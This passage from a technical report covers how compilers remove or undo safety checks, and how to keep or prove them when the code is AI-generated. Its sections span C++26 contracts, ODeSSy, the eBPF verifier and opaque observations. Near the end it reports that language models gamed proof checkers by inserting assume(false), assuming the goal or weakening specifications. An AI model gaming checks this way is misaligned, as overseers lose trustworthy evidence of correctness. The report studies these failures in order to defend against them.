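| observe | yes | the program calls a violation handler and continues if the handler returns |
| enforce | yes | the program calls the handler and terminates if the handler returns |
| quick-enforce | yes | the program terminates at once, without calling the handler |

The source code does not specify which semantics applies. Each compiler has its own way for users to choose, usually an option, and the choice may differ from one assertion to the next. The draft standard recommends *enforce* as the default.

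This flexibility has divided the C++ committee. Opponents object that someone reading the source cannot tell whether a condition will be tested. The problem is worst in programs built from separately compiled parts. Two parts may each contain a copy of the same small function, one compiled with *enforce* and the other with *ignore*. The linker, the tool that joins the parts, normally keeps only one copy, so code compiled with *enforce* may call a function whose assertions are not tested. Opponents also note that the condition can contain undefined behaviour. An assertion that `x + 100 > x` has the same weakness as the overflow test above, even under *enforce*.

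Supporters reply that the old `assert` macro already has both problems, and that programmers write more assertions if they can switch them off where speed matters. The design also forbids the compiler from deleting other checks on the assumption that an ignored assertion's condition is true.

The committee voted contracts into the draft of C++26 in February 2025 and closed the draft to new features that June. ISO, the international standards body, can publish the standard only if national standards bodies approve it in a final ballot, planned for 2026.

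For generated code, *quick-enforce* has an advantage over *enforce* because it runs no violation handler. Where the compiler allows it, a program can supply its own handler, so the generator may write the handler as well as the function. A handler that never returns can keep the program running after a violation, for example by throwing an exception that the program catches elsewhere. Either setting helps only if someone other than the generator controls the build and applies the setting to every part of the program.

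### A rule for deciding which checks may go

A compiler can delete a check that never fails in an execution without undefined behavior. But generated code may have undefined behavior, so the check may still be needed. Removing it is safe only if it cannot fail in any execution allowed by the threat model, which states what an attacker or a faulty component might do.

If the operator trusts a program completely, T lies within L and the compiler's reasoning is good enough. For generated code, T includes executions outside L, such as a run that writes past the end of an array. The compiler treats a check that fails only in those executions as redundant, even though someone may have added the check to catch them.

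**A compiler may therefore remove a check only if the specification still holds without it in every execution that the threat model allows.** Applying this rule to a check takes three steps.

1. List the facts from which the removal follows, such as "`col` stays below 150" or "`tun` is not null".
2. Find out what guarantees each fact. The trusted computing base can guarantee it, and so can another check that stays in place. If the only guarantee is that the generated program behaves well, the check has to stay.
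3. Ask whether the removal loses an effect that the specification mentions, such as the erasure of a key.

Removing the null-pointer check fails the second step, because the check is redundant only under the assumption that the driver never reads through a null pointer. Removing the `memset` fails the third step if the specification requires that keys not remain in memory. No fact about the program justifies switching off an `assert`, so the rule forbids it unless someone has justified the removal separately.

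Wang and colleagues' work suggests a partial test. They define C⋆, an imaginary dialect of C in which operations such as signed overflow have a fixed meaning. If a removal is legal in C⋆, it does not depend on the program avoiding those operations. The test is partial because C⋆ does not stop a stray write from changing a variable that the removal relied on.

### The rule applied to checks A, B and C

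A compiler can often remove **Check A**, which keeps pixel accesses inside their arrays. In the loop above, the last pixel that the function reads is in column 2,980 of row 1,980, which is slot 5,942,980, below the limit of 5,999,999. The loop limits and the array's length show that these reads stay in range, provided nothing else overwrites the loop counters. In C, a stray write from another part of the program could overwrite them, so the compiler may remove Check A from these reads only if every write in the same memory is either checked or known to stay in range. If the function takes the photograph's dimensions from the uploaded file instead of using fixed numbers, some code must also compare the loop limits with the array's real length before the reads can go unchecked.

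The position of check A matters too. Suppose the generator puts it after the read:

```c
unsigned char p = photo[i];
if (i < 0 || i >= 6000000) abort();
```

If the compiler knows that `photo` has 6,000,000 slots, it may conclude from the first line that `i` is in range and delete the second. It may also delete a check that comes before the read if that check only adds one to an error counter and lets the read go ahead. The read happens whether or not the check fails, so the compiler may again assume that `i` is in range.

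Even a correctly placed check can fail if the compiler makes a wrong assumption about what its failing branch does. Before dividing, Postgres tested for a zero divisor and, if it found one, called an error function that never returned. According to Xu and colleagues, gcc assumed that the function would return and, on one type of processor, moved the division ahead of the test. A zero divisor then crashed the program before the test ran.

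**Check B** compares the thumbnail's dimensions with the requested ones. A compiler that sees the generated function and the check together may find code like this:

```c
thumb.width = req.width;
/* generated code fills in the pixels */
if (thumb.width != req.width) reject();
```

If nothing in between assigns to either width, the compiler deletes the test. That deletion depends on the generated code not changing either variable, so under the rule the test should stay. The test is also poor because it compares the request with a label that the generated code wrote. A better test would measure the finished file after the function returns, and the compiler could not predict that result. If a trusted image library sets the width and the generated code cannot change it, the compiler may remove the original test.

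**Check C**, which confines file writes to `/thumbs`, has to stay. The destination of a write depends on the file name and the state of the file system, and neither is fixed when the compiler runs. Even if the name is a constant such as `/thumbs/42.jpg`, it may be a link to a file in another directory, so the compiler has no grounds for deleting a check that uses the operating system to resolve the name. The main risk of losing check C is that the generator writes it as an `assert` and the build disables assertions.

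### When one read becomes two

A compiler can also undo a check without deleting it. In this example, `shared` points to memory that another thread, a part of the program running at the same time, can change:

```c
unsigned n = *shared;
if (n < 8) action[n]();
```

The source code reads the number once, tests it, and uses it to choose one of eight functions to call. To avoid storing `n`, the compiler may produce machine instructions that correspond to this:

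```c
if (*shared < 8) action[*shared]();
```

The program now reads the memory twice. If another thread changes the value from 3 to 5,000 between the reads, 3 passes the check, but the program uses 5,000 to choose where to jump. C lets the compiler add the second read because it treats uncoordinated access by two threads as undefined behaviour, so the compiler may assume that both reads return the same value.

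A double fetch occurs when a program checks a shared value and then reads it from memory again, and a compiler can introduce the second read. Xu and colleagues describe a case in the Linux kernel where gcc 4.8 added a second read of a shared pointer after the kernel had checked the first, and the developers had to force a single read. WarpAttack, an attack published in 2023, uses compiler-created double fetches to get around control-flow integrity, a protection that lets a program jump only to approved places. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) cites WarpAttack as an example of a compiler weakening a security mechanism.

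The removal rule covers this case if merging or splitting reads counts as a change to the check. The compiler's version is correct only if no other thread writes to the memory, and a generated program with several threads may not meet this condition. Check C has the same problem if it tests a file name in memory that another thread can change between the test and the write.

### How often compilers undo checks

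Much of the evidence comes from sanitizers, tools that insert checks into a program to expose undefined behaviour. Song, Lettner and colleagues (2018) classify these checks as a form of reference monitor in *SoK*, their survey of sanitizers. Sanitizers differ from protections in released software mainly in their purpose, finding bugs before release, and in how much slowdown their users will accept.

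In *Don't Look UB*, Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023) identified 17 optimisations in Clang that make a sanitizer miss an error it would otherwise report. They found them by differential testing, which compares how differently compiled versions of a program behave. They then searched open-source projects for bugs that these optimisations had hidden and found 19 (the conference summary gives 20), in programs including the Windows compatibility layer WINE. A modified optimiser that avoids the problem added 4 percent to the overhead.

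The errors disappear because the optimiser may replace an undefined operation with a well-defined one before the sanitizer inserts its check. *[RFC] Safe Optimizations for Sanitizers*, a proposal to the developers of LLVM, the framework underlying Clang, reports that most of the problems affect two sanitizers that insert their checks late. A third, which inserts them before optimisation, is fairly resistant. How much this matters depends on what the check is for. If the optimiser deletes an out-of-range read whose value nobody used, a monitor that only has to prevent such reads no longer needs the check, because the read doesn't happen. But a tester would miss a warning about a real defect that may reappear in the next build.

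Inserting checks early does not help if the checks rely on undefined behaviour. Lim, Ganapathy and Nagarakatte, in *Compiler Optimizations with Retrofitting Transformations* (2017), wrote a simple tool that adds overflow tests to C programs, using comparisons such as `a > a + b`. LLVM removed the comparisons for the same reason it would have removed a programmer's. Lim and colleagues also built a detector that compares, before and after optimisation, the conditions under which a program reaches each guarded operation. On nine small benchmark programs protected by two existing tools, it examined 1,193 guarded operations and confirmed that 1,130 were still protected. It ran out of time on 22 and could not confirm the other 41. They did not examine all 41, so some may be false alarms.

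Xu and colleagues looked for the problem in released software and compilers by reading 4,827 bug reports and patches selected from gcc, LLVM and the Linux kernel. They counted a bug only if it was absent from the unoptimised program and resulted from an optimisation that the language permits. They found 122 such bugs of 48 types and reproduced 34 of the types. In 60 of the bugs, the compiler had removed security-related code. Assumptions made by the compiler, such as the absence of undefined behaviour, led to 95 of the bugs. The other 27 involved properties that the language does not cover, such as timing and how long a secret stays in memory.

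*CISB-Bench*, published in October 2026, is a dataset for testing tools that detect these bugs. Pradhan and colleagues started with 35,711 reports on gcc and LLVM and used automatic filters to reduce them to 429 short C programs. Two undergraduates independently judged whether the compiler had caused a security problem in each program. They agreed on 86 percent, and a doctoral researcher settled the remaining 60 cases. In total, 280 programs had security bugs introduced by the compiler, and 149 only appeared to. In 86 of those 149, the compiler's change was harmless, so a missing check is easy to mistake for a vulnerability.

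*CISB-Bench* includes cases in which the compiler itself was faulty, whereas *Silent Bugs Matter* excludes them. In one *CISB-Bench* case, Clang omitted a bounds check that the user had requested, because the program computed the out-of-range address in one step and read from it in the next. Neither collection shows what share of all checks compilers wrongly remove, because both started from existing reports and selected the most likely ones. The 429 programs come from only 283 separate reports, so many of them are related.

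## Removing a check by proving it can never fail

The reasons why a check is dead may be scattered across a program, and an ordinary optimiser that looks at one kind of fact at a time will leave such a check in place. A slower method translates the question into logic and gives it to an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a formula about numbers and bits can be true. The formula is

Context ∧ TrapCond.

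Context describes everything that must hold when the program reaches the check, and TrapCond is the condition under which the check fails. If no values satisfy both, the formula is unsatisfiable, no execution can take the failing branch, and the optimiser may delete the check. If the solver finds values that satisfy both, or runs out of time, the check stays. For the dead check in the thumbnail loop, Context includes `col < 150` and TrapCond is `col >= 150`, so no value of `col` satisfies both.

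*Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) presents ODeSSy, which implements this method by adding about five thousand lines to LLVM. ODeSSy looks for branches to a call that stops the program. Bounds and overflow checks in Swift, Rust and Julia take this form in LLVM's intermediate representation, as do the checks a sanitizer adds to C.

To build Context, ODeSSy works backwards from the check through the calculations and branches that lead to it. It stops at function calls, memory reads, and variables that change with each loop iteration, and lets the solver assign them any value. This errs towards keeping checks, because a formula that has no solution when these values are unrestricted also has none for the values that occur in real runs.

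### Combining two facts about one loop

The free choice of values often makes the solver find failures that cannot happen, so ODeSSy also imports facts that LLVM has already worked out. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha illustrate this with a Swift program for SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of some data. One of its loops has this form, with `mix` standing for the arithmetic:

```swift
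for t in 16..<64 {
    if t - 16 >= w.count { trap() }    // check added by Swift
    w[t] = mix(w[t-16], w[t-15], w[t-7], w[t-2])
}
```

The array `w` has 64 slots and `t` runs from 16 to 63, so `w[t-16]` reads only slots 0 to 47. But neither Swift's optimiser nor LLVM's removes the check on this read.

LLVM has the two facts it needs. One analysis follows how loop variables change and finds that t − 16 is below 48. Another tracks the values that functions can return and finds that the array's length n is 64. No LLVM analysis combines them. With only the first fact, the check might fail because n could be 10. With only the second, it might fail because t − 16 could be 100. ODeSSy gives both facts to the solver:

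t − 16 < 48 ∧ n = 64 ∧ t − 16 ≥ n.

No values satisfy this formula, so ODeSSy deletes the check. The proof in the compiled program is longer. It uses six facts, four from three LLVM analyses and two from earlier branches. Leaving out any one of them makes the formula satisfiable. Seven such proofs let LLVM unroll the loop, copying its body so that the processor spends less time on loop control. The program then ran 1.105 times as fast.

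For a loop that advances in irregular steps, LLVM may have no useful bound, in which case ODeSSy tries induction. It builds one formula for the check failing in the first iteration and another for the check failing in an iteration that follows one where it passed. If both formulas are unsatisfiable, the check never fails.

For Julia's standard matrix multiplication, the proof also requires a fact about memory. The program reads an array's length before the loop and compares it with the loop limit. The bounds check inside the loop reads the length again, and between the two reads the program writes to another array. If that write could change the stored length, the earlier comparison would not guarantee that the check passes. ODeSSy treats the two lengths as equal only if LLVM's memory analysis shows that no write between the reads can change the stored length. With this fact, it proves that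 9 of the program's 16 checks can never fail.

### One test in front of a loop

Some checks can fail, but only on inputs that no real machine can hold. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha give the example of a Julia compressor that works through an array `data` of length n. Its inner loop tests that `i+len` is at most n before it reads `data[i+len]`. The bounds check on that read can still fail, because 64-bit integers in Julia wrap around. If n is close to 2⁶³, `i+len` can overflow to −2⁶³, which passes the test and gives a negative index. The solver found this case, so it could not prove that the check never fails, although the array would need about 9 exabytes of memory.

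ODeSSy handles such loops by guard synthesis. It searches for a guard, a condition that is quick to test, depends only on values that stay fixed during the loop, and ensures that no check in the loop can fail. For the compressor, it found 0 < n < 2⁶². The compiler then keeps the original loop with all its checks and adds a copy without them. The program tests the guard once, before the loop starts, and runs the copy if the guard holds. Otherwise, it runs the original.

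Let Γ stand for the known facts and H for the guard. The guard must pass two queries:

- Γ ∧ H ∧ TrapCond must be unsatisfiable, so that the check cannot fail in the fast copy.
- Γ ∧ H must be satisfiable, because a guard that contradicts the known facts would never let the fast copy run.

ODeSSy starts with a set of simple comparisons, such as "n is at most 2³⁰" or "the array is longer than the largest index the loop can reach". If together they rule out a failure, it drops those the proof does not need and loosens the remaining limits as far as the solver allows, so the guard holds for more inputs.

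If the photograph's length is known only at run time, the thumbnail function could use a guard. The loop reads no slot beyond 5,942,980, so one test that the array has more than 5,942,980 slots replaces 15,000 comparisons. If the array is too short, the function runs the checked loop instead, which stops at the first out-of-bounds read.

Choosing between two copies of a loop is an older technique. *CHOP* (2019) describes a tool that runs a test before a loop and, if the test passes, uses a copy of the loop without bounds checks. LLVM can also split a loop around its range checks. On the Julia compressor, LLVM's method removed no checks, while ODeSSy's guard removed all four with a limit of 60 seconds per query.

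### Proofs from contradictory premises

An unsatisfiable formula justifies removing a check only if the contradiction involves the failure condition. Suppose a bug in ODeSSy's translation adds both n = 64 and n = 32 to Context. No values satisfy Context, so adding any failure condition also gives an unsatisfiable formula, and every check that depends on this context looks as if it can never fail.

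The vacuity test catches such proofs by removing TrapCond and running the solver on Context alone. If Context is still unsatisfiable, ODeSSy keeps the check and reports the problem. It may keep a truly dead check, since the context of unreachable code is also contradictory, but this slows the program only a little.

By default, ODeSSy runs this test only on the guards it synthesises. For other removals the test is a debugging option, because it needs an extra query each time. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha found no vacuous proofs in the vast majority of their audits. The option is worth turning on for generated code, because the median proof took only 7.8 milliseconds. However, the test cannot catch a premise that is false but consistent with the rest. If ODeSSy wrongly records the length of a 32-slot array as 64, Context remains satisfiable and ODeSSy still removes the check.

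### What the removals gain and what they cost

Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha tried ODeSSy on 17 benchmarks in C, Swift, Rust and Julia, six from existing software and eleven they wrote themselves. ODeSSy deleted 885 of the 5,138 checks that LLVM's own optimiser had left, or 17 percent. The table gives some of the results on an x86 server. The ceiling is the speedup from switching off all the checks.

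| Benchmark | Language | Speedup | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ77 compressor, 60 s per query | Julia | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| LZ77 compressor, 10 s per query | Julia | 1.45 | 4.01 |
| matrix multiplication (standard library) | Julia | 3.78 | 4.15 |
| Base64 encoder | Swift | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| zstd, compression | C | 1.057 | 1.069 |
| zlib | C | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| CryptoSwift | Swift | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| LZ77 compressor | Swift | 0.83 | 0.83 |

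Seven of the 17 benchmarks gained more than 10 percent. The largest gains came from Julia programs that Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha edited by hand to match what ODeSSy had proved. They did this because Julia compiles programs as they run and cannot use ODeSSy's output.

Removing a check helps if the check was blocking another optimisation in a loop that runs often. In the matrix multiplication, removing the checks on two of the four array accesses in the innermost loop let LLVM generate code that processes several elements at once. ODeSSy removed 208 stopping points from zlib with almost no effect on speed, because they were in code that rarely runs. In zstd, removing 13 recovered most of the speed lost to its checks.

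Four benchmarks became slower. Removing a check can change how LLVM arranges the surrounding code, and the new arrangement is sometimes slower. The Swift LZ77 compressor slows down just as much when all its checks are off. On an Apple laptop, the same program ran 1.32 times as fast after ODeSSy's removals, but a Rust version that had gained 3 percent on the server fell to 0.75 times its original speed. Anyone who removes checks for speed therefore has to measure the result on the machine that will run the program.

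Proving also slows compilation. On 13 of the benchmarks, a quick setting that allows 10 milliseconds per query made the whole compile take a median of 1.49 times as long as usual, and it found 382 of the 885 proofs. The thorough setting used for the table allows 10 seconds per query. With it, the compile took a median of 3.49 times as long, and 44.4 times in the worst case. A query that finishes close to its time limit may succeed in one build and time out in the next, so two builds of the same source can contain different checks.

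ODeSSy can also store its verdicts and reuse them for functions that have not changed. For a typical change to checked code in zlib, this reduced ODeSSy's time from 330 seconds to 23. A generator that rewrites the whole program each time would lose most of that saving.

### What a removal depends on

ODeSSy's removal of a check is correct only if its solver, Z3, is right when it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, ODeSSy translates the program into logic correctly, and the facts it imports from LLVM about ranges, loop limits and memory are true. All three are part of the trusted computing base, and a mistake in any of them can make ODeSSy delete a needed check without warning.

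ODeSSy also assumes by default that memory holds defined values and that two reads of an unchanged location agree. Whether an operator can accept this depends on the language. In C, the assumption fails if the program reads uninitialised memory or if two threads access the same data without coordination. Both are undefined behaviour, so the assumption depends on the generated program behaving well, and the removal rule of the previous section doesn't allow a check to be removed on that basis. A stray write in C could also change a length that LLVM's memory analysis treats as fixed. In Rust, the compiler rejects uncoordinated access unless the program uses the language's `unsafe` features. Swift and Julia always initialise an array's length but leave uncoordinated access undefined.

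ODeSSy has an option that drops the assumption and treats every value read from memory as possibly undefined. With this option, it proves only 3 of the 16 checks in the matrix multiplication dead, down from 9.

### Code that arrives with a proof

ODeSSy starts with a checked program and removes the checks it can. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an alternative called proof-carrying code. The operating system's kernel publishes a safety policy, and an untrusted supplier delivers machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel validates the proof, then runs the code without checks.

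Necula and Lee tested the idea by writing packet filters, small programs that select network packets, in assembly language. Validating each filter took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once, after which the filter ran with no overhead. These filters were faster than filters written in a safe language or protected by software fault isolation, a technique that keeps a program's memory accesses inside a fixed region.

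This division of labour suits AI-written programs. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is much easier, and the kernel's check doesn't depend on who found the proof, so the generator or any other untrusted tool can do the search. The difficulty is the size of the proofs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that an attempt to bring the idea to modern Linux produced very large proofs, and that the project disbanded.

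### The eBPF verifier

Linux does something similar without requiring a proof from the supplier. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to filter traffic or monitor the system, and a part of the kernel called the verifier examines each program before it loads. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier starts with the program's control flow, then follows every possible path from the first instruction, simulating each step and recording what each register (a storage slot in the processor) could contain. The program loads only if the verifier can establish that every step is safe.

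The verifier has to be fast, so it tracks each register separately, which makes it reject some safe programs. Cai and colleagues describe a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes u bytes, and the second starts at position u and takes at most 800 − u bytes, so it never goes past byte 800. The verifier records only that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, calculates that the second write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

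If an optimiser cannot prove that a check never fails, the program runs somewhat slower, but if the eBPF verifier cannot prove a program safe, the program cannot run. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) found that 27 of 72 changes made by developers of popular eBPF projects to satisfy the verifier split a large program into smaller ones. AI systems also struggle to satisfy the verifier. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a language model repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs in one attempt, and 38 when a tool showed it where the verifier had lost the proof.

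Contradictory facts also cause false rejections. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, trace the problem to dead branches, which no run can take. On such a branch, the verifier could record both that a register is at most 10 and that its bits encode 15. This contradiction shows that the branch is dead, but the verifier reset the register to "any value" and kept checking, so it could reject the program for something that never happens. In one production incident, false rejections after a reboot disconnected a whole cluster. Detecting these contradictions and skipping the dead branches added 1.48 percent to the verifier's work on average.

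### Certificates for the cases the verifier cannot prove

Two recent projects bring back proof-carrying code for programs that the verifier wrongly rejects. When the verifier cannot show that a safety condition C holds on a path with conditions P, it forms P ∧ ¬C, which has the same structure as ODeSSy's query. A solver outside the kernel looks for a contradiction and writes its proof as a step-by-step certificate. The kernel checks each step, so it does not have to trust the solver. The certificate for the 800-byte buffer has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long.

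The kernel's safety now depends on the code that checks certificates being correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the 5,000-line checker of one of these projects. The checker accepted some steps without checking them, including 7.2 percent of the steps in the project's own test programs.

Another bug was a rule of algebra that is true for ordinary integers but false for integers stored in a fixed number of bits. The rule simplifies the comparison y·a < x·a by comparing y with x and taking the sign of a into account. With signed 8-bit numbers, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. For y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the original comparison is therefore −128 < 0, which is true, but the rule reduces it to 64 < 0, which is false. Anything can be proved from one false equation, so Cai and colleagues could build a 13-step certificate that "proved" any safety condition, and a kernel with the faulty checker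 accepted forged certificates.

Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable. It rejects the forged certificates and checks most genuine ones in about 12 microseconds. Its guarantee still depends on the verifier that builds the formula, the C compiler, and several definitions and tools used in the proof.

Cai and colleagues used the AI systems Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker and the proofs about it. They do not rely on these systems for correctness, because the proof assistant Lean checks every proof.

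### What a bug in the verifier costs

If the verifier makes a mistake, an unsafe program can run inside the kernel with no check left to stop it. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes a bug in which the verifier combined a register's new range with an outdated one, so it could treat the register as having a single known value when the real value was different. OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the bug's severity 8.8 out of 10.

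A similar bug made the verifier apply facts it had derived about one register to others. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43070*, an attacker could use the bug to reach memory outside the permitted area and perhaps gain privileges. Red Hat rates it moderate because only administrators can load eBPF programs on its system. An operator who loads AI-written eBPF programs with administrator rights gives up that protection.

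Even a perfect verifier checks only the rules in its policy. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bugs in programs that the verifier accepts. For example, a monitoring program may fill only part of a buffer but send all of it, including leftover data that looks like kernel addresses. *Heimdall*'s tool, working with a language model, found nine such bugs in real programs, and the developers have confirmed and fixed eight.

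### Assumptions that the generator writes

Many languages let a programmer tell the compiler that a check is unnecessary. In Julia, `@inbounds` removes the bounds checks from an array access. In Rust, `get_unchecked` reads a slot without checking its number. C++23 has an `assume` attribute, which declares a condition to be true:

```cpp
[[assume(photo_len >= 6000000)]];
```

The compiler may assume this condition holds, because a program that breaks it has undefined behaviour. The thumbnail loop reads only within that length, so this line lets the compiler delete every check on those reads. If a user uploads a smaller photograph, the function reads past the end of the array.

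Experienced programmers use these annotations for good reasons. Julia's own standard library contains them, and programmers sometimes know things that a compiler cannot work out. But when the generator writes one, the untrusted party is vouching for its own code. **An annotation from the generator should therefore count as a claim to be proved.**

Language models have written false or empty assumptions when a tool judged their work. Much of the evidence comes from Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs but accepts `assume` statements without proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model's proof for a function that must report whether every number in a list is below a limit. The model put exactly that claim in an `assume` at the end of the function, so Verus accepted the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports models that wrote `assume(false)`,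 from which anything follows, or weakened the specification until it was trivially true. Neither paper shows that the models would do the same in ordinary programming.

The vacuity test catches `assume(false)`, because it makes Context unsatisfiable. It misses the assumption about `photo_len`, which contradicts nothing. To treat an assumption A as a claim, the optimiser asks the solver whether

Context ∧ ¬A

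is satisfiable, using only facts that do not come from the generator or that it has already proved. Otherwise, two unproved assumptions could each serve as the proof of the other. If the formula is unsatisfiable, A is true and the optimiser may use it. If not, the optimiser ignores A and keeps the checks.

An unproved assumption can still be used as a guard. For the photograph, the solver cannot prove that `photo_len` is at least 6,000,000, because the length depends on the upload. The compiler can insert a single test of this condition before the loop. If the condition holds, the program runs the unchecked copy. Otherwise it runs the checked loop, which is slower but still safe.

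This works only if the compiler has not already acted on the annotation. ODeSSy runs after a full round of ordinary optimisation, and by then LLVM may have used an `assume` to delete a check. `@inbounds` and `get_unchecked` leave no check for ODeSSy to examine. Whoever controls the build must first remove the generator's assumptions and restore the missing checks. Julia has an option that ignores `@inbounds`, and a Rust build can reject code that uses `unsafe`, which `get_unchecked` requires. The solver can then remove the checks it proves dead. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha followed this order in their Julia experiments, adding `@inbounds` only where ODeSSy had proved that the check could not fail.

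Searching the source for forbidden words is a weaker defence. In an example from *TLA-Verus* (2026), a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands, hides `assume(false)` under another name. *TLA-Verus* accepts a proof only if two further checks confirm that the model has neither changed the task nor faked the proof. Some assumptions are legitimate, such as those about hardware or a library that the tool cannot see. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* therefore compares the program's assumptions before and after the model worked on it, and rejects any that the model added.

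## Making a check survive optimisation

If nobody can prove that a check never fails, the check must stay in the compiled program, but a correct compiler does not guarantee that it will.

A check survives compilation if, in every execution that the threat model allows, the compiled program performs the guarded action only when the source check would have let it through. The compiler may still move the check, merge it with another, or remove it under the removal rule. Whether an erasure survives depends on the values in memory. When `encrypt_photo` returns, the 32 bytes that held the key must be zero.

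Vu, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations*, formally define what it means to survive optimisation. The programmer marks observations, which are points where certain variables or memory locations must hold the values the source code gives them. A transformation preserves the observations if it keeps the program's input and output, every observation, the observed values, and any order the programmer has imposed.

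*Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) requires every leak in the compiled program to match a leak in the source with the same inputs and the same cause. It does so because requiring only that secure source programs stay secure would not restrict the compiler when the source already leaks. For example, a program that stops when a key is invalid reveals whether the key is valid, which breaks noninterference. Under the weaker requirement, the compiler could then delete the code that erases the key and expose the whole key.

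### Volatile accesses and assembly barriers

Programmers often protect an erasure by writing the zeros through a `volatile` pointer, because the compiler has to carry out volatile accesses. This protects only the access itself. Herring (2025), in *Partial program correctness*, describes a failed attempt to protect a neighbouring check:

```cpp
if (p == nullptr) log("null pointer");
if (on_fire()) std::abort();      // reads a volatile variable, always false
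if (*p >= 5) log("too large");
```

The compiler cannot assume that `on_fire` returns false, and the compiled program must read the volatile variable. If the read returns false and `p` is null, the third line has undefined behaviour. The program may then do anything, including undoing the first log message, so the compiler has to preserve the first test only for the case where the program aborts.

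Other tricks hide a calculation from the optimiser. The encryption library mbedTLS puts part of a constant-time calculation in a separate function and stops the compiler from inlining it (copying it into its caller). Vu and colleagues warn that a later version of the same compiler may optimise the calculation despite this.

A more precise trick uses inline assembly, machine instructions that a programmer places inside C code. Compilers such as gcc rely on the programmer's description of what these instructions read and change, and do not examine the instructions themselves. There need not be any. An empty piece of assembly can protect check B:

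```c
thumb.width = req.width;
/* generated code fills in the pixels */
__asm__ volatile ("" : "+m" (thumb.width) : : "memory");
if (thumb.width != req.width) reject();
```

The quotation marks would normally contain the assembly instructions. The rest of the line declares that the assembly may change `thumb.width` and other memory. The compiler must therefore read the width again, and it can no longer assume that the two widths are equal and delete the comparison. If a stray write in the generated code has changed the width, the check now catches it.

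Nothing forbids compilers from analysing inline assembly in future, so a barrier that works today could fail after an upgrade.

### Inserting checks before or after the optimiser

A tool that adds checks automatically can add them before or after optimisation. Adding them before lets the optimiser remove redundant checks, which makes the program faster, but the optimiser may also remove checks that the monitor needs. The optimiser cannot remove checks added after it has run, but the program then keeps every redundant check, so the thumbnail function would perform all 30,000 of its comparisons.

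According to Lim and colleagues, many tools compromise by optimising the program, inserting the checks, and optimising again. The second round removes redundant checks, but it also brings back the risk of removing needed ones. Skipping the second round can slow the program considerably.

The second round of optimisation can also damage a check without removing it. SoftBoundCETS, a tool that guards memory accesses in C, passes the limits of each array to a function through a separate stack. The function looks up the limits by argument position, so those for the second argument are in the second entry. Lim and colleagues found that LLVM sometimes deleted an unused first argument after the tool had inserted its checks. The second argument then became the first, so its check used the wrong limits and reported errors that had not happened.

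Checks that a tool adds after the main optimiser may still not survive, because the compiler's code generator also performs some optimisations. Only a tool that rewrites the finished binary runs after all the compiler's optimisations.

For generated code, a reasonable compromise is to insert checks late in compilation and let only a prover such as ODeSSy remove them, using only facts that the removal rule allows.

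### Opaque observations

Vu and colleagues make the result of a protection observable, so that the as-if rule itself forbids its removal. Their modified version of LLVM adds functions that the compiler treats specially, called built-ins. One extra line protects the key erasure:

```c
memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
__builtin_io(__builtin_observe_mem(key));
```

The line works in four steps.

1. `__builtin_observe_mem` performs an artificial read of the buffer and returns a value called a token.
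2. The read is opaque. The compiler can see that it uses the buffer, but it may not work out how the token depends on what is there. The token is in fact always the same, but the compiler has to treat it as unknown, so it cannot replace the read with a constant.
3. `__builtin_io` uses the token in an input/output event. Such events are observable, so the compiler must keep this one, and it therefore needs the token. The only way to get the token is to perform the read on the values that the source puts in the buffer. The zeros now have a reader, so the `memset` is no longer a dead store.
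4. When the compiler writes out the machine code, it drops both built-ins. The instructions that write the zeros remain, because all the optimisations that could have deleted them are over.

Vu and colleagues call the link from the read to the event an opaque chain. The chain preserves the read only if information from the read reaches the event. If the program subtracted the token from itself and used the result in the event, the result would always be zero, and the compiler could drop the read.

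The same method protects redundant checks. Some smart-card programs keep a second copy of a loop counter to detect physical tampering. An ordinary compiler deletes the comparison because it can prove that the copies are always equal. If the programmer makes one copy opaque, the compiler can no longer prove this and keeps the comparison.

Vu and colleagues proved the method correct for a simplified language and tested their implementation on 31 small programs with 616 observations. All 616 reached the machine code with the right values at each of six optimisation settings. The proof applies only to single-threaded programs without undefined behaviour, so it covers the erasure of a key in such a program but not an overflow check that relies on undefined arithmetic.

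The method also cannot stop the compiler from adding branches. One constant-time function multiplied by a secret bit b to select one of two numbers. Even with the mask and the final result opaque, the compiler inferred that x · b was either 0 or x and produced a jump that depended on b. Rewriting the multiplication fixed that case, but Vu and colleagues know of no general solution.

Programs protected in this way ran 1.2 to 12.6 times as fast as the same programs with optimisation switched off, a crude alternative that some developers of smart-card software use. The harmonic mean was 2.8. Compilation usually took less than 10 percent longer, but it took 13 to 70 percent longer for two programs with a protection after every statement. The measurements do not show how much slower a protected program is than an optimised one without protections.

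### Observable checkpoints in C++26

C++26 changes the as-if rule to protect effects that come before undefined behaviour. Suppose check A only reports a bad slot number and lets the program continue:

```cpp
if (i >= 6000000) std::fputs("slot out of range\n", stderr);
unsigned char p = photo[i];
```

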